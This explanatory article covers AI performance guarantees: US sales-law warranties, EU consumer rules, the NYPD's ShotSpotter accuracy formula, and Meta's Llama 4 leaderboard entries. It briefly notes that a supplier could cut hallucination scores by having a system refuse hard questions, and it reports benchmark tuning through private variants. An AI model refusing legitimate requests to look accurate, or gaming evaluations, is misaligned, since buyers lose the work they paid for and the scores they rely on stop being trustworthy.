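# Performance guarantees in AI contracts, and what happens between measurements

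## What suppliers promise about AI performance, and when the promise is tested

A performance guarantee is a contractual promise that a system will reach a stated level of performance, with a consequence if it does not. Buyers of AI ask for such promises because they can't judge the product by looking at it. A program that sorts invoices or answers customers can run without interruption and still make many mistakes. Shumaker's *The Artificial Intelligence Benchmark*, a US law firm's guide for buyers, says that traditional software contracts rely on feature lists and uptime, which don't show whether a system that is "up" is producing reliable outputs.

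An accuracy guarantee is meant to fill that gap, but how much it fills depends on the wording. A supplier can keep its promise exactly while the system does badly on the buyer's cases in ordinary use.

Suppliers make these promises in several legal forms. A warranty is a promise about the quality of what the supplier provides. If the supplier breaches it, the buyer has a legal remedy, usually damages. A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a service contract that sets measured targets and the consequences of missing them, often a service credit, which reduces the fees the customer owes. An acceptance test is one that a delivered system must pass before the buyer has to accept and pay for it.

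In practice, acceptance tests, warranties and service-level agreements (SLAs) differ mostly in when they apply and how much effort they take to enforce. An acceptance test happens once, before the buyer pays. A buyer who relies on a warranty usually complains later, and has to prove both the breach and the loss. An SLA applies every month, and the buyer can claim credits without proving a loss, but the credits tend to be small.

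*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, gives a typical scale of credits for downtime. It is a 59-page set of model clauses for companies buying AI, which the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade body, issued in 2026. Under its template service-level agreement, the supplier promises that the service will be available 99.9% of the time each month, and the customer gets a 10% credit if availability is between 99.5% and 99.9%. A customer paying $20,000 a month would get $2,000 for almost three hours of downtime, whatever the outage cost the business.

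### Four parts, and a clause about invoices

Every performance guarantee, whatever its legal form, has four parts:

- The contracted metric is the formula by which the contract scores performance.
- The cases sampled are the ones that go into the score. Often they form a test set, a fixed collection of cases with known answers.
- The measurement window is the moment or period in which performance counts towards the guarantee.
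- The remedy is what the buyer gets when the score falls short.

In a hypothetical example, a company buys a system that assigns each incoming invoice to a category in its accounts. The contract includes this term: "The system shall classify at least 90% of the invoices in Test Set A correctly."

The metric is the share of correct answers, and every invoice counts equally. Suppose Test Set A is made up of 920 ordinary bills and 80 credit notes, which reduce what the company owes. A system that gets 905 of the ordinary bills right and all 80 credit notes wrong scores 90.5% and passes. If 900 of the 1,000 invoices belong in one category, a program that puts every invoice in that category without reading any of them also passes.

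The size of the sample also matters. Suppose the parties draw 200 invoices at random from the buyer's files, and the system's true rate across all of the buyer's invoices is 88%. It would still pass a 90% threshold by chance about 23% of the time. If the supplier may try again on a fresh sample after each failure, the chance of passing within three attempts is better than even. A system with a true rate of 92% would fail about 12% of the time, so an honest supplier also has a reason to dislike small tests. With 2,000 invoices, the 88% system would pass only about three times in a thousand.

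The clause contains no measurement window and no remedy. Here is what else the parties would find themselves arguing about:

- Who holds Test Set A? If the supplier has it, its engineers can adjust the system until the score rises without an equal gain on other invoices, which is called tuning to the test. If only the buyer has it, the supplier has to trust that the buyer chose the cases fairly.
- Who decides what "correctly" means? The score needs a ground truth, the correct answer for each case, and two accountants may disagree about whether a laptop repair belongs under equipment or maintenance.
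- Which version do the parties test? The supplier might demonstrate one model and run a cheaper one in production.
- Where does the test run, and does anyone help? A person quietly correcting doubtful cases would lift the score.
- What happens after sign-off? The buyer's suppliers, invoice layouts and tax codes will change, while Test Set A stays as it was. A change in performance over time, because the cases, the world or the system has changed, is called drift.
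- What follows a failure? It could be a second attempt, a lower price or the end of the contract.

Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark*, the second half of the firm's guide, gives a checklist for what it calls a benchmark clause, which sets how the parties will test the system. The firm wants criteria specific enough that two reasonable parties looking at the same results would reach the same conclusion. It also recommends testing on the equipment the buyer will actually use, with data that represents real usage, and agreeing in advance how either side can challenge a result. The UK law firm Wiggin (2025) notes that some AI systems return different answers to the same input, so an agreed threshold suits their contracts better than a single pass-or-fail run.

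A longer clause could close most of these gaps. It might read, "In each calendar month of the term, the system in live use shall classify correctly at least 90% of 500 invoices that the buyer draws at random from that month's invoices. If it does not, that month's fee falls by 20%, and after two such months in a row the buyer may terminate." The parties would still have to agree who labels the sample, which would take 25 hours a month at three minutes an invoice. The supplier would also carry the risk that the buyer's invoices become harder to classify, and it would presumably charge for that risk or refuse the clause.

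### When US sales law dates the breach

If a contract sets no measurement window, the law may supply one. For a sale of goods in the United States, it is normally the moment of delivery.

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that US states enact as their own statutes, and its Article 2 governs sales of goods. The Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes* (2025) adapt the model's numbering, so section 2-313 becomes 72.3130.

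Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods, making a promise about them, describing them, or showing a sample or model. The statement or sample must become "part of the basis of the bargain", but the seller need not use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. A sales proposal that says a system "classifies 90% of invoices correctly" can therefore bind the supplier. Mere praise is not a warranty, so a phrase like "industry leading" almost certainly can't. Shumaker reports that many AI contracts describe performance only in phrases of this second kind.

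Demonstrations are harder to classify. The official comment on the section, which the D.C. Council publishes alongside the District of Columbia's code, presumes that a seller who shows a sample means the goods to match it. The presumption is strong for a sample drawn from existing stock and weaker for a model that stands in for goods not yet on hand. A demonstration on twenty hand-picked invoices looks more like this kind of model than a sample. Under section 2-317, exact technical specifications also displace an inconsistent sample. So if a demonstration scored 98% but the contract specifies 90%, the supplier has probably promised only 90%.

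Two further warranties arise even if nobody states them. Section 2-314 implies a warranty of merchantability in sales by merchants, which requires, among other things, that the goods be fit for their ordinary purposes. Section 2-315 implies a warranty that the goods are fit for the buyer's particular purpose, if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill. Neither section sets a numerical standard, so a buyer who argues that 84% accuracy is unmerchantable has to show what counts as ordinary in the trade. For a new kind of AI product, there may be no settled answer.

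Sellers can exclude both implied warranties fairly easily under section 2-316. A written exclusion of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, an exclusion of fitness must be conspicuous and in writing, and an expression like "as is" usually removes both. The drafters explained the merchantability rule in another comment that the D.C. Council carries, saying that buyers take this warranty so much for granted that excluding it risks surprising them. A buyer who examines the goods before contracting also loses the implied warranties for any defect that the examination should have revealed, so a trial run before signing can reduce the buyer's protection.

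Express warranties are much harder to disclaim. A court ignores a disclaimer that cannot reasonably be read as consistent with the express promise. In the drafters' view, a general clause disclaiming "all warranties, express or implied" does not reduce the seller's obligation to deliver what it described. A supplier's better defence is often the written contract. Under section 2-202, earlier statements cannot contradict a document that the parties meant to be final, and if the court finds the document complete and exclusive, they cannot add to it either. A buyer may therefore be unable to enforce the 90% figure on a slide unless the contract includes it.

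Acceptance weakens the buyer's position. Before acceptance, the buyer may reject goods that fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract. Under section 2-606, the buyer accepts by declaring, after a reasonable chance to inspect, that the goods conform or that it will keep them anyway. The buyer also accepts by failing to reject the goods in time or by treating them as its own. After acceptance, the buyer owes the price and can no longer reject the goods. It must prove any breach, and it loses every remedy unless it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the breach or should have discovered it.

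Under Section 2-608, the buyer can revoke acceptance only for a defect that substantially impairs the value of the goods. The buyer must have reasonably expected the seller to cure the defect, or have missed it because it was hard to find or because the seller gave assurances. Invoice errors among thousands of correct entries fit the "hard to find" condition rather well. But the buyer can revoke only if the goods do not conform to the contract, and a system that got 90% of Test Set A right did what the clause required.

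The timing rule is in section 2-725. The New York State Senate's *Statute of Limitations in Contracts for Sale* (2014) has the same wording as Oregon's text. A buyer has four years to sue, and the parties can shorten that to as little as one year but cannot lengthen it. The period starts when the breach occurs, whether or not the buyer knows of it. A breach of warranty occurs "when tender of delivery is made", unless the warranty "explicitly extends to future performance" and the buyer can discover the breach only by waiting for that performance. In that case, the period starts when the buyer discovers the breach or should have discovered it.

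Suppose now that the contract promises 90% on the buyer's own invoices, without mentioning a period, and that the supplier delivers on 1 March 2026:

- The system classifies 84% correctly from the first day, but nobody checks until April 2030. The supplier broke its promise, and the buyer is a month too late to sue.
- The system classifies 93% correctly on delivery and 84% a year later, because the invoices have changed. The buyer has no claim at all, since the goods conformed when they arrived.

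Section 2-714 normally measures damages as of the same date, by comparing the value of the goods as accepted with the value they would have had as warranted, at the time and place of acceptance.

Courts have disagreed about how explicit a promise of future performance must be. *Balog v. Center Art Gallery-Hawaii* (1990) concerned artworks that a gallery had sold as Salvador Dalí's. According to the Hawaii Legislature's notes to the statute, the federal court in Hawaii held that a merchant's warranty that an artwork is authentic counts as an express warranty of future performance, which is enough to delay the time limit. In *Rosen v. Spanierman*, decided the same year, a federal appeals court applying New York law found no warranty of future performance in a gallery's guarantee that a painting was by John Singer Sargent. A software buyer would be unwise to count on a ruling like Hawaii's,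 because accuracy can fall after a sale, while the authorship of an artwork stays the same. The contract can state a promise of future performance directly, with words such as "in each calendar month of the term".

### How far the Code reaches software

All of this applies to goods, which the Code defines as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. Software fits that definition poorly, and courts have split on whether it qualifies. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's annotations, a state appeals court held in *Micro-Managers v. Gregory* (1988) that a contract to develop software was primarily for services and fell outside the Code. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods.

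Many AI purchases mix goods and services, for example a scanner sold with a subscription to the service that reads its scans. Law360's *Mass. Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services* quotes the Code's drafters as saying that most courts used to ask what such a deal was predominantly about, and then applied Article 2 in full or not at all. The Minnesota House notes in a summary of the Code's 2022 amendments that the line between goods and services has blurred and that some courts have struggled to apply the proper law.

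The 2022 amendments split the transaction instead. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Proposes Adoption of 2022 UCC Amendments for Hybrid Transactions* gives the example of an air-conditioning system whose installation costs more than the equipment. The buyer would have had no Code warranties under the old approach, but the amendments apply them to the equipment. Oregon has adopted the amended text, and its definition of a hybrid transaction includes a sale of goods combined with services or with a licence of other property. For the company with the scanner, if the service is the larger part of the deal, the Code's warranties would cover the scanner but not the accuracy of the reading.

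A subscription to a purely hosted AI service fits the Code's sales rules even less well. The Code defines a sale as passing title to the buyer for a price, and a subscriber doesn't get title to anything. The drafters wrote that warranties "need not be confined" to sales contracts, so a court could apply the rules by analogy, but that possibility is weak protection. For hosted AI, the customer's protection comes mainly from whatever the written terms provide.

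### The European rule for consumers

EU consumer law, by contrast, requires a digital service supplied continuously over a period to conform throughout that period. This rule comes from Directive 2019/770, which covers digital content and digital services that businesses supply to consumers. Member states have applied its rules since January 2022. To conform, a service must match the contract and have the qualities and performance that are normal for services of the same type and that the consumer can reasonably expect.

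Suppose a household bookkeeping app, rather than the company's invoice system, sorts 93% of receipts correctly in January and 84% in October. Only the January figure would count under the delivery rule of US sales law, but the consumer can complain about the October figure under the directive. The trader must also prove that the service conformed when the problem appeared, whereas an American buyer who has accepted goods must prove the breach. The consumer can demand a correction and, if that fails, a lower price or an end to the contract.

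The directive also restricts updates to a continuing service that go beyond what conformity requires. The contract must give a valid reason for the change, and the trader must tell the consumer about it clearly and may not charge for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer can generally end the contract within 30 days at no cost.

The directive has two large limits. It sets no accuracy figure, so the October complaint depends on showing that users of such apps can reasonably expect better than 84% accuracy. It also protects only consumers, so a company buying an invoice system from another company must negotiate for any similar protection.

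### What buyers obtain in current contracts

Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (April 2026) reports that standard agreements for hosted AI products frequently disclaim any warranty of accuracy or fitness for purpose. The law firm says that when a system does important work, buyers increasingly refuse those terms, and more deals include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to put things right when outputs fall short. It describes the shift as slow and notes that thresholds take a lot of time to write.

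That report comes from practitioners at a firm that advises both buyers and sellers on such terms, and it isn't based on a count of contracts. It is probably more accurate for large customers with bargaining power than for others.

Some of the commitments buyers win are also weaker than they sound. Wiggin observes that parties often negotiate specific accuracy or fairness thresholds for higher-risk uses, such as medical diagnostics. But it also notes that service levels often promise a process, such as good data quality and timely investigation of problems, rather than a result. A supplier can keep a promise to investigate promptly without reducing the error rate.

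Reed Smith's *Contractual considerations* describes the "accuracy SLA", a commitment that outputs will be accurate a stated percentage of the time, and suppliers' usual objection that the customer may be feeding the system poor data. Bridge and colleagues expect suppliers to add that AI accuracy is inherently probabilistic and that the parties may dispute the method of measurement. They advise buyers to concede that the commitment is statistical, specify the measurement in detail, and limit the promise to tasks where measurement is feasible. This seems a fair answer, since a promise of 90% accuracy is already statistical. The objection about poor data is the strongest of the three, and it gives suppliers a respectable reason to prefer a fixed test set to the buyer's live cases.

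Model updates are another problem. The lawyer Walter (2026) warns in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* that a customer may have little contractual protection if a provider replaces the model after the customer has spent months building a process around it. Shumaker proposes that any material change, such as a new model version or a different model provider, trigger a new round of tests, with advance notice and a right to roll back if the scores drop. The firm says many deals fail on this point because vendors want to update continuously and customers want stability.

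In the opinion piece *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, Sweeney (2026) argues that vendors should share accountability for the results they promise, but that a contract only compensates the buyer after the damage has happened. Sweeney puts more weight on proof before signature and on keeping other options open. That is sensible, but proof before signature has the same weakness as an acceptance test because it measures performance on only one occasion.

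The toolkit by Bridge and colleagues has the most detailed buyer-side drafting, with its performance terms under the heading "Possible Future Issues". The provider warrants that outputs will be "materially accurate" and will meet numerical accuracy targets. It also promises not to make changes that materially degrade any service level. If a proposed change is likely to do so, the provider must give notice, and the customer can stay on the old version or terminate the affected part of the agreement without penalty. A separate clause on version pinning lets the customer keep using a named model version for a stated time. The suggested period is 12 months, followed by at least 90 days' notice before the provider withdraws support.

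The toolkit's metrics partly account for how a supplier might meet one target at the expense of another. The "hallucination rate" is the percentage of outputs containing inaccurate, fabricated or unsupported claims. A supplier could lower it by having the system decline every difficult question. A cap on the "refusal rate", the share of legitimate requests that the system declines or fails to process, limits this.

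The template's remedies are weaker for accuracy than for availability. Its graded service credits, which rise to 50% of the monthly fee, apply only to availability, so a provider that misses an accuracy target owes no credit. The customer can terminate and recover prepaid fees only after two consecutive misses. The customer keeps its other legal remedies, and the toolkit tells buyers to insist on this because providers like to make credits the only remedy. The customer would need evidence to use those remedies, but under the template the provider measures performance and reports it monthly. The customer gets reasonable access to the data, and the provider's data settles any dispute.

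The toolkit's template does not specify what the provider would measure. The accuracy percentages are blank, as one would expect in a template. Schedule A-1, the annex meant to define the tasks, test cases, labelling, and method and frequency of measurement, is the hardest part of the work, but the toolkit includes only a placeholder marked "to be drafted".

The accuracy targets apply to a specified validation set (also called a test set), not to the customer's live cases. If the customer pins the model version and the validation set stays the same, the provider will report much the same score every month, regardless of how accurately the model processes the customer's own invoices.

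## New York's gunshot-detection contract: a 90% target that ignores false alarms

New York City's police contract for gunshot detection avoids the main weakness of that template. It scores the supplier every month in each of the five boroughs, using live incidents instead of a fixed test set, and low scores can lead to a service credit. However, the contracted metric counts a false alarm as a success.

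The system, ShotSpotter, listens for gunfire through more than 2,000 acoustic sensors around the city. Its supplier was also called ShotSpotter until April 2023, when it became SoundThinking. The police paid the company $45.4 million between August 2014 and June 2023. The *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, issued in June 2024 by the New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, sets out the formula for the 90% target and the counts behind it.

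### From a loud noise to an alert

When a loud, sudden sound reaches enough sensors, ShotSpotter's software calculates where it came from and classifies it. It discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire and passes the rest to a review centre, where an employee of the supplier listens to the recording, studies the shape of the sound wave, and confirms or changes the classification. The company aims to finish this within 60 seconds, and in June 2023 the average time from the sound to the alert was 43 seconds.

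Most sounds that the sensors pick up are never reported to the police. If a reviewer decides that a sound was gunfire, the police receive an alert with the location and the number of shots, and officers go to investigate.

When the police department renewed the contract in 2021, it added a service-level agreement. The supplier promised to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the coverage areas and to locate it within 25 metres. The promise leaves out guns with silencers and rounds of .25 calibre or smaller. The target took effect in March 2022, and the parties measure it with this formula:

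Score = published incidents / (published incidents + missed incidents + false negatives)

A published incident is any alert that the reviewers send to the police. A missed incident is a confirmed outdoor shooting that the sensors did not detect. A false negative is a shooting that the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed as something else. The company learns of both errors from the police, who hear of the shooting in another way, such as a 911 call.

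### Nine false alarms cancel one missed shooting

In December 2022 the company published 143 alerts for Manhattan. There were also ten missed incidents and eight false negatives. The score was 143 / (143 + 10 + 8), or 89%, just short of the 90% target.

If the company had published 19 more alerts that month, all for fireworks or backfiring cars, its score would have been 162 / 180, or exactly 90%. The formula allows this, but nothing in the audit suggests that the company padded its alerts. The company also pays reviewers to dismiss many sounds, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to flood the police with alerts.

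The score reaches 90% when there are at least nine published alerts for every reported error, whether or not those alerts were for real gunfire. So nine false alarms can offset one missed shooting. Rejecting more false alarms lowers the score. If 43 of Manhattan's 143 alerts in December were false and a more careful reviewer had rejected them, its score would have been 100 / 118, or 85%.

The formula also counts a missed shooting against the company only if the police confirm it, but counts an alert in the company's favour without checking that shots were fired. The best citywide confirmation rate in any month the auditors sampled was 20%. December was not among those months, but if the police had confirmed 20% of its Manhattan alerts, counting only those would give 29 alerts against 18 errors, for a score of 62%. That isn't a fair estimate of the detection rate, because many unconfirmed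 alerts may have been real, but it gives an idea of how much the 89% depends on unverified alerts.

The formula, as the auditors give it, also has no term for alerts that report the wrong location, although the contract promises a location within 25 metres.

### Why December cost the company nothing

The police get a credit of two weeks' fees for a borough only if it scores below 90% in at least two months of a quarter. Manhattan met the target in October and November, so its miss in December did not trigger a credit. The borough had missed twice in each of the previous two quarters, and the auditors verified that the company deducted those credits from its invoices.

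| Quarter of 2022 | Manhattan's monthly scores | Months below 90% | Credit for Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | 88%, 92%, 86% | 2 | $23,173 |
| July to September | 84%, 90%, 88% | 2 | $23,173 |
| October to December | 91%, 93%, 89% | 1 | None |

The dollar amounts come from SoundThinking (2024), a letter in which the company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, replied to the audit. It lists scores and credits through June 2024, including two more credits, for Staten Island in the second quarter of 2022 and Manhattan in the third quarter of 2023. The credits total $90,756 over nine quarters, or roughly 0.5% of what the police paid, based on the annual fees in the same list. Even if every borough failed in every quarter, the company would lose about $1.1 million a year, or 15% of its fees.

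The company's list conflicts with the audit on one point. The auditors wrote that in 2022 ShotSpotter met its targets everywhere except Manhattan, but the list shows nine monthly scores below 90% in the other four boroughs that year, including 81% in Staten Island in July. The list is probably right, because the company had no reason to invent failures.

Between April 2022 and June 2024, 18 of the 135 monthly borough scores were below 90%, and ten of those 18 led to no credit. In July 2022, for example, four of the five boroughs missed the target, but only Manhattan missed it again in the same quarter.

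The two-month rule is still reasonable, because monthly incident counts are small enough for luck to shift the score. With as many incidents as Manhattan had in December, a system with a true score of 93% would fall below 90% in about 6% of months. If a single bad month triggered a credit, the vendor would owe one in about one quarter out of six. Under the two-month rule, it would owe one in about one quarter out of a hundred. However, the rule also means that the vendor owes no credit for a quarter with only one bad month, even if that month is very bad.

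### What officers found at the scene

The auditors also checked how often the police could confirm that an alert came from a shooting. The police department records an alert as confirmed if officers recover evidence such as a gun, shell casings or video, find a victim or an eyewitness, or make an arrest at the scene. A 911 call reporting the shooting is also enough.

By that standard, the police confirmed 20% of alerts in July 2022 and 17% in September 2022. From January to June 2023, the monthly rate was between 8% and 13%. The auditors did not choose these months at random. They picked July 2022 because the contractual score was at its lowest, and they warn against projecting the results. But in the first half of 2023, every borough scored 90% or above on the contract's own measure in every month.

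June 2023 has the most detail. Officers responded to 940 alerts:

- They confirmed 122, or 13%.
- They classed 47, or 5%, as unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers.
- They could not confirm the other 771, or 82%.

Unfounded alerts took an average of 20 minutes each and unconfirmed ones took 32, for a total of 426.9 hours in the month. That total assumes one officer responded to each alert, and it doubles if two did. The police replied that officers already on patrol handle these alerts without overtime, and that the recorded closing time isn't always when they leave.

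Brad Lander, then the New York City Comptroller, later put the point more strongly in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), saying that false positives send officers out to backfires and other loud noises "nearly 87 percent of the time". His claim counts every unconfirmed alert as false, but the audit does not establish that they all were.

The police and the company object to the confirmation rate, with good reason, because real shootings can go unconfirmed. A revolver keeps its casings, and someone who fires from a car may drive away with them. Most bullets hit nobody, victims and witnesses often leave or refuse to talk, and many alerts come at night, when officers can't access private cameras. The police add that detectives follow up most alerts and may confirm a shooting later. But police records include only the first result, so nobody can tell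 how often they do.

The June figures therefore show only that the share of alerts that were real gunfire was somewhere between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was gunfire. The contracted score does not narrow that range.

SoundThinking attached five recordings of unconfirmed alerts to its letter and argues that even an untrained listener can tell they are gunshots. The recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts are real, but the company chose them, so they don't show what share are. Independent listeners could estimate the share that sounds like gunfire to within about seven percentage points by judging a random sample of 200 of June's 771 unconfirmed recordings. They would still mistake some fireworks for guns, so someone would have to test them on known sounds first.

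The company complains more broadly that the auditors measured the wrong thing, since the system is meant to get help to victims quickly. The auditors did look at speed, and found that in June 2023 officers reached the scene of a ShotSpotter alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for 911 calls about shots fired outdoors. The police say the true gap is wider, because people hesitate before they call. They may well be right, but the credits depend on neither response time nor false alarms.

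The auditors recommended a performance standard that accounts for unconfirmed alerts. The police replied that they were open to one but that the auditors had not proposed any. One modest option would be to cap the share of alerts that officers class as unfounded. The police already record that number, and it excludes unconfirmed alerts, so using it would avoid the dispute over them.

### Shootings that nobody reports

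Missed shootings are harder to count than false alarms, because officers visit the scene of every alert but go to a shooting the sensors missed only if someone reports it.

SoundThinking argues that its product is needed because people rarely report gunfire. Its letter cites a 2018 report in which the city's police commissioner estimated that 75% to 80% of shots-fired incidents are never reported to 911. If so, most of the shootings that ShotSpotter misses are left out of the formula.

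In Sacramento, California, only 607 of the 4,136 ShotSpotter activations from 2020 to 2024, about 15%, had a matching call from the public. These figures come from the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025), a staff report and contract prepared for a council vote on 9 September 2025.

Suppose that all of those activations were gunfire, that people report missed shootings as often as detected ones, and that every report reaches the company. If a system detects 570 of 1,000 shootings, residents report about 63 of the 430 it misses. The New York formula gives 570 / (570 + 63), or 90%, so a system that detects 57% of shootings meets a 90% target. In 2024, only about 11% of Sacramento's activations had a matching call. At that rate, a system that detected half of all shootings would pass.

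These figures describe the worst system that could pass under the stated assumptions, not ShotSpotter's real detection rate. The first assumption favors the company, but the result is the same without it. If a third of the activations were fireworks that nobody phoned in, the reporting rate for real gunfire would be 22%, and residents would report about 95 of the 430 misses. But the system would also send 285 false alerts alongside the 570 detected shootings, and the formula counts the false alerts as successes. The score would be 855 / (855 + 95), which is still 90%. Police are more likely to learn of shootings that injure someone, so the uncounted misses are probably less serious on average.

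To measure the true detection rate, a buyer has to create cases with known answers. The police could fire test rounds at recorded times and places without warning the reviewers, then count the alerts. This would be expensive in a dense city, and a few dozen shots would give only a rough estimate, but the result would not depend on anyone calling to report gunfire.

### The company's 97% figure

SoundThinking's letter also cites an independent review that put ShotSpotter's accuracy above 97% across all customers. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) reports a similar figure. SoundThinking commissioned the audit, which covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021.

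Edgeworth obtained the number of alerts for each location, the possible errors that clients had reported, and the company's conclusion about each report. It checked these data against a sample of the monthly scorecards that clients receive and recalculated the rates. Accuracy was 97.69%, and clients had reported that 0.36% of alerts were not gunfire.

Unlike the New York formula, this method counts false alarms and wrong locations as errors, but only if a client reports them and the company agrees. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was false, so they have little reason to file a report. Many false alarms appear to go uncounted as a result. In June 2023, New York police classed 5% of alerts as unfounded, about fourteen times the rate in Edgeworth's data. The comparison is rough because it sets one month in one city against three years of data from all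 clients.

Edgeworth checked whether under-reporting of errors affected its accuracy estimate. When it excluded the clients that reported errors least often, up to the bottom tenth, the estimate fell by less than one percentage point. The result was similar when it instead assumed that these clients had reported errors as often as the client at the 5th or 10th percentile.

Removing the tenth of clients that report the fewest errors would reveal a few silent clients among many diligent ones, but it would change very little if nearly every police force reports only a small part of the errors. The study is good evidence that the company calculated its accuracy rate correctly. But 97.69% is close to a best-case estimate of how often ShotSpotter is right, because it counts every alert that drew no complaint as correct.

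### Sacramento's weaker remedy

SoundThinking describes New York's terms as stricter than those of any other customer, partly because most cities score the whole coverage area together instead of borough by borough. The Sacramento agreement supports that claim, at least as far as the remedy is concerned. It would run to June 2030 for about $531,000 a year, and it contains three standards:

- The system will detect 90% of eligible outdoor gunfire and locate it within 25 metres.
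- Reviewers will publish 90% of gunshot incidents in less than 60 seconds.
- The service will be available 99.9% of the time.

Sacramento gets a credit only for a quarter in which ShotSpotter misses at least two of its three targets. The company could miss half of all reported shootings and owe nothing, as long as it met its targets for review speed and uptime. The credit is one free week of service for the affected area, compared with two weeks in New York, and Sacramento receives it only when it renews the contract. A free week for all three of the city's coverage areas would be worth about $10,200.

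Sacramento's formula improves on New York's by counting a wrong location as an error. Read literally, it is also stricter about successes. It defines an accurate location as one within 25 metres of "the confirmed shooter's location", and an unconfirmed alert could hardly meet that definition. But the agreement requires physical or other credible evidence only for errors, and about 85% of the city's activations had no call from the public, so the parties may well count every alert as a success, as New York does. Under either reading, a false alarm does not count against the company.

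The instructions to reviewers also favor sending an alert. If a reviewer is unsure whether a sound was gunfire, the police get an alert for "probable gunfire". This is sensible if missing a victim is much worse than making a wasted trip, and many police chiefs would presumably choose the same. But the formula gives the company a financial reason to send these alerts even where the police would not want them.

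The agreement excludes the days around New Year's Eve and Independence Day, when the company filters fireworks more heavily. Heavier filtering presumably discards some gunshots too, and the formula would count those as errors if anyone reported them. The agreement also makes the city responsible for telling the company about missed shootings, so a city that doesn't report them will see a better score. It protects against small samples better than New York's two-month rule does, because it requires at least 30 days of data and at least 30 incidents, or ten per square mile for larger systems.

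Sacramento's best protection is its right to end the agreement, which doesn't depend on accuracy and would let the city leave over false alarms. Either side may end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and the city then gets back the unused part of its annual fee.

### New York's contract until 2027

The auditors advised the police not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. The police refused, arguing that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public and that they could not feasibly evaluate it before the renewal.

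In February 2025 the New York City Comptroller declined to register the renewal for procedural reasons. The company had tried to add an option for a fourth year at a higher price, and the police had signed the changed terms without the necessary legal approvals. The Comptroller's office said the audit played no part in the decision, because its power over registration covers only procedure.

Thirteen days later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The company described the same 90% accuracy obligation and said its monthly scores averaged 94% in 2024. The contract runs to the end of 2027, according to Hearing Hearings, an unofficial record of City Council hearings.

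Better data may arrive before then. *Bill Would Require NYPD to Release Data on Shots-Fired Incidents* notes that the police have published data on shootings only when someone is hurt or killed. At a hearing on the bill in June 2026, the police acknowledged that they have no systematic data on confirmed gunfire, even though their complaint forms include a box for it. They asked for a year to comply instead of 120 days, and for quarterly reports instead of weekly ones.

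Parascandola, a reporter for the New York *Daily News*, writes that the Council later passed the law unanimously. As introduced, *NYC Council Introduction 935* (intro.nyc, 2026) would require the date, time, location and circumstances of each confirmed discharge, except shots fired by on-duty officers. Anyone who also had the alert records could then work out which alerts matched confirmed gunfire and which confirmed shootings ShotSpotter missed. Shootings that nobody reports would still be absent from both sets of records.

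## Tuning to the test: Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

A supplier that knows what a test looks like can prepare for it. ShotSpotter's supplier can't prepare for its monthly score this way, because nobody knows in advance where the next shots will come from. In April 2025, however, Meta entered one version of its Llama 4 model on a public leaderboard and released a different one.

Meta had no contractual duty to achieve a particular score on the leaderboard, and no customer's payment depended on one. But a supplier can quote a published score in a sales proposal, and a buyer can copy it into a specification. A contract clause that relies on such a score has all of the score's faults.

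### Second place, then 32nd

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. If two models have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability a / (a + b). The score is a logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes.

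Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, credited "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* places this above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the score put Meta in second place, or fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

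A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the Arena entry as a version optimised for chat that "also performs well on LMArena" (*Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, 2025). LMArena replied that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Willison records that LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its policies.

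Meta had disclosed the substitution, but only in three words beside the number. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports.

A different model earned the second place on the Arena, but the public model was decent. Epoch AI, a research group, merges many benchmarks into one index, and its page *Llama 4 Maverick* places the public model 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at the time.

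Suppose a contract had said, "The supplier shall provide Llama 4 Maverick, which scores 1417 on Chatbot Arena." The buyer would argue that the number describes the model it is getting. The supplier would answer that the sentence reports a past result, that Meta's announcement named the version that earned the score, and that the contract never promised that version. The buyer may well have the better argument, but it could have avoided the dispute if the contract had named the exact version and required it to reach the score.

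### Twenty-seven private variants

The Llama 4 entry was one of many that Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the board, and they disclose this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on about 5,800 contests collected from the site between January and March 2025 to find models running under aliases, using evidence that includes the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. It reports 27 private variants from Meta, all in the weeks before Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate board for image tasks, for a total of 43. A provider could test all its variants and publish only the score it liked best.

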